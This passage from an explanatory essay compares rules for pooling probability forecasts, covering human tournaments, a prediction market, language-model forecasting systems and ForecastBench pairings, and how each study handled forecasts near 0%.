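The tournament's headline results are hard to interpret as evidence about pooling rules. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a blog post accompanying the AI Impacts page, Kokotajlo (2019) reports that the team's official forecasts beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The control forecast was an average of ordinary forecasters, while the official one combined weighting and extremizing with training, teamwork and, from the second year, superforecasters. According to AI Impacts, one superforecaster using no formula beat the extremizing algorithm in the second year.

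The market in the 2024 study also shows another way to handle a near-certain forecaster. Its price followed the formula

$$\ln\frac{\text{price}}{100-\text{price}}=\frac{q_{\text{yes}}-q_{\text{no}}}{250},$$

where the price is in dollars out of 100 and $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers of contracts that traders have bought on each outcome. Purchases therefore add up in log odds, as separate pieces of evidence do. But each trader started with only $10,000. If the price stood at $15 and the fifth expert spent the whole sum on "no", it would fall only to about $10. Pushing it to 10 cents, the expert's own 0.1%, would cost about $125,000. The expert could earn more influence by being right on other questions, so the market weights people by track record and limits how far any one of them can move the result.

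### When the median beats the linear pool

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues studied a different sample from the same tournament in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (June 2026). They used language models to rate the reasons volunteers wrote for their forecasts. To test whether the ratings could improve a pooled forecast, they took the first thirty forecasts on each question, provided all thirty arrived within two weeks of its opening. They then compared the mean and the median of all thirty, the best-ranked twenty and the best-ranked ten.

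The median generally had the better Brier score, which Karvetski and colleagues attribute to its resistance to outlying forecasts. Their use of early forecasts probably helped. Near-certain forecasts in Moore and colleagues' data were least reliable soon after a question opened, so the median should do well at that stage because it ignores how extreme they are. Karvetski and colleagues did not test a log-odds pool, which beat the median in the Metaculus test and in the logit-model study.

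Selecting forecasters helped again, most clearly when the pool kept those who had been most accurate in the previous season or whose explanations had generally been rated highly. Selecting individual forecasts by the ratings of their own explanations barely improved the median. Those ratings were a better guide to poor forecasts than to excellent ones, and poor forecasts at the extremes hardly affect a median.

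### Pooled forecasts from language models

Language models now produce enough forecasts to test pooling rules on thousands of questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model research the same question separately. Single runs were unstable because a copy might miss a key fact or rely on the wrong base rate. The plain average of many runs was much steadier, and many advanced methods of combining them failed to beat it.

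When another model read all the forecasts and their reasoning and then chose a final number, its answers were substantially less accurate than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. Results improved when the model looked for points of disagreement and searched for facts that would settle them before answering. A planner does much the same by asking the fifth expert where the 0.1% came from.

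The system then extremizes the result, because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model forecasting 60% when the right answer is 85%. Correcting that would mean multiplying the log odds by about 4.3, which would also turn a forecast of 5% into about 1 in 300,000. A correction that suits moderate forecasts can therefore be much too strong near 0%. With search, pooling and this final correction, the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of regularly updated forecasting questions. It did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 harder questions, but averaging its forecasts with those prices did better than the prices alone.

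*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. It used ForecastBench data on 70 models in 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had answered the same questions. In each group, the researchers compared pairs of the other models with the model that had the best Brier score, 1,121 pairs in all. They tried equal weights and weights learned from half the data, and scored every pool on the other half.

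| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of its score | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |

Neither average was clearly better with equal weights, but the linear pool scored much better with learned weights, the reverse of the usual result for human forecasters. A likely reason is that the learned weights didn't have to add up to 1. With two weights of 0.4, a linear pool turns two forecasts of 50% into 40%, so it can correct models that overestimate how often events happen. The log-odds pool in this test leaves two forecasts of 50% at 50% whatever the weights. A log-odds pool with an added constant, as in the recalibration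 curve described earlier, would have been a fairer comparison.

The study's design also gave the learned weights some advantage. The researchers split the data at random by subquestion, so closely related items, such as whether it will rain in two cities and whether it will rain in only one of them, could end up in different halves. Both learned rules had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

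Pooling more than two models added little. Three weaker models could match the best one in 12 of the 16 groups, compared with 11 for two, and using four or five brought no further gain.

### How these tests treated forecasts near 0%

All these comparisons had to do something about forecasts that the log-odds formula can't handle or that the data source didn't record.

| Test | Treatment of very low forecasts |
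|---|---|
| Seaver | No forecasts below 5% |
| Metaculus comparison | Whole percentages from 1% to 99% only |
| Satopää and colleagues, superforecasters | 0% became 0.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | A single 0% made the pool 0%, unless another model said 100% |

Unusually, Peng and colleagues applied the last of these to every rule, including the linear pool. If one model gave 0% and the other gave 40%, their linear pool was 0% instead of 20%. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a linear pool's resistance to exact zeros is an advantage. They also used the Brier score, which penalizes a wrong 0% hardly more than a wrong 5%.

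The Metaculus comparison did not allow forecasts below 1%. Raising the fifth expert's forecast to that minimum would make the five experts' log-odds pool 10.4% instead of 6.8%. The crowds were also much larger than a typical expert panel. When one person out of 78 moves from 10% to 1%, the pooled odds fall by only about 3%. The scores therefore mostly reflect how each rule handles the general spread of forecasts in a crowd, and are weak evidence of how it handles one near-certain expert among five.

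The IARPA tournament included many forecasts of 0%, but Kokotajlo notes that these were on questions for which a reasonable answer was meant to lie between 10% and 90%. On such questions, a forecast of 0.1% usually reflects late news or a mistake. An engineer's estimate that a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing this year may reflect neither, and none of the comparisons here scored pools of such forecasts.

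Such a test would need far more questions than any of these studies had. For example, four published estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war range from 0.39% to 2.21%. Their linear pool is 1.10% and their log-odds pool is 0.84%. Distinguishing between those two rates using only outcomes would take more than 5,000 independent questions of the same kind.
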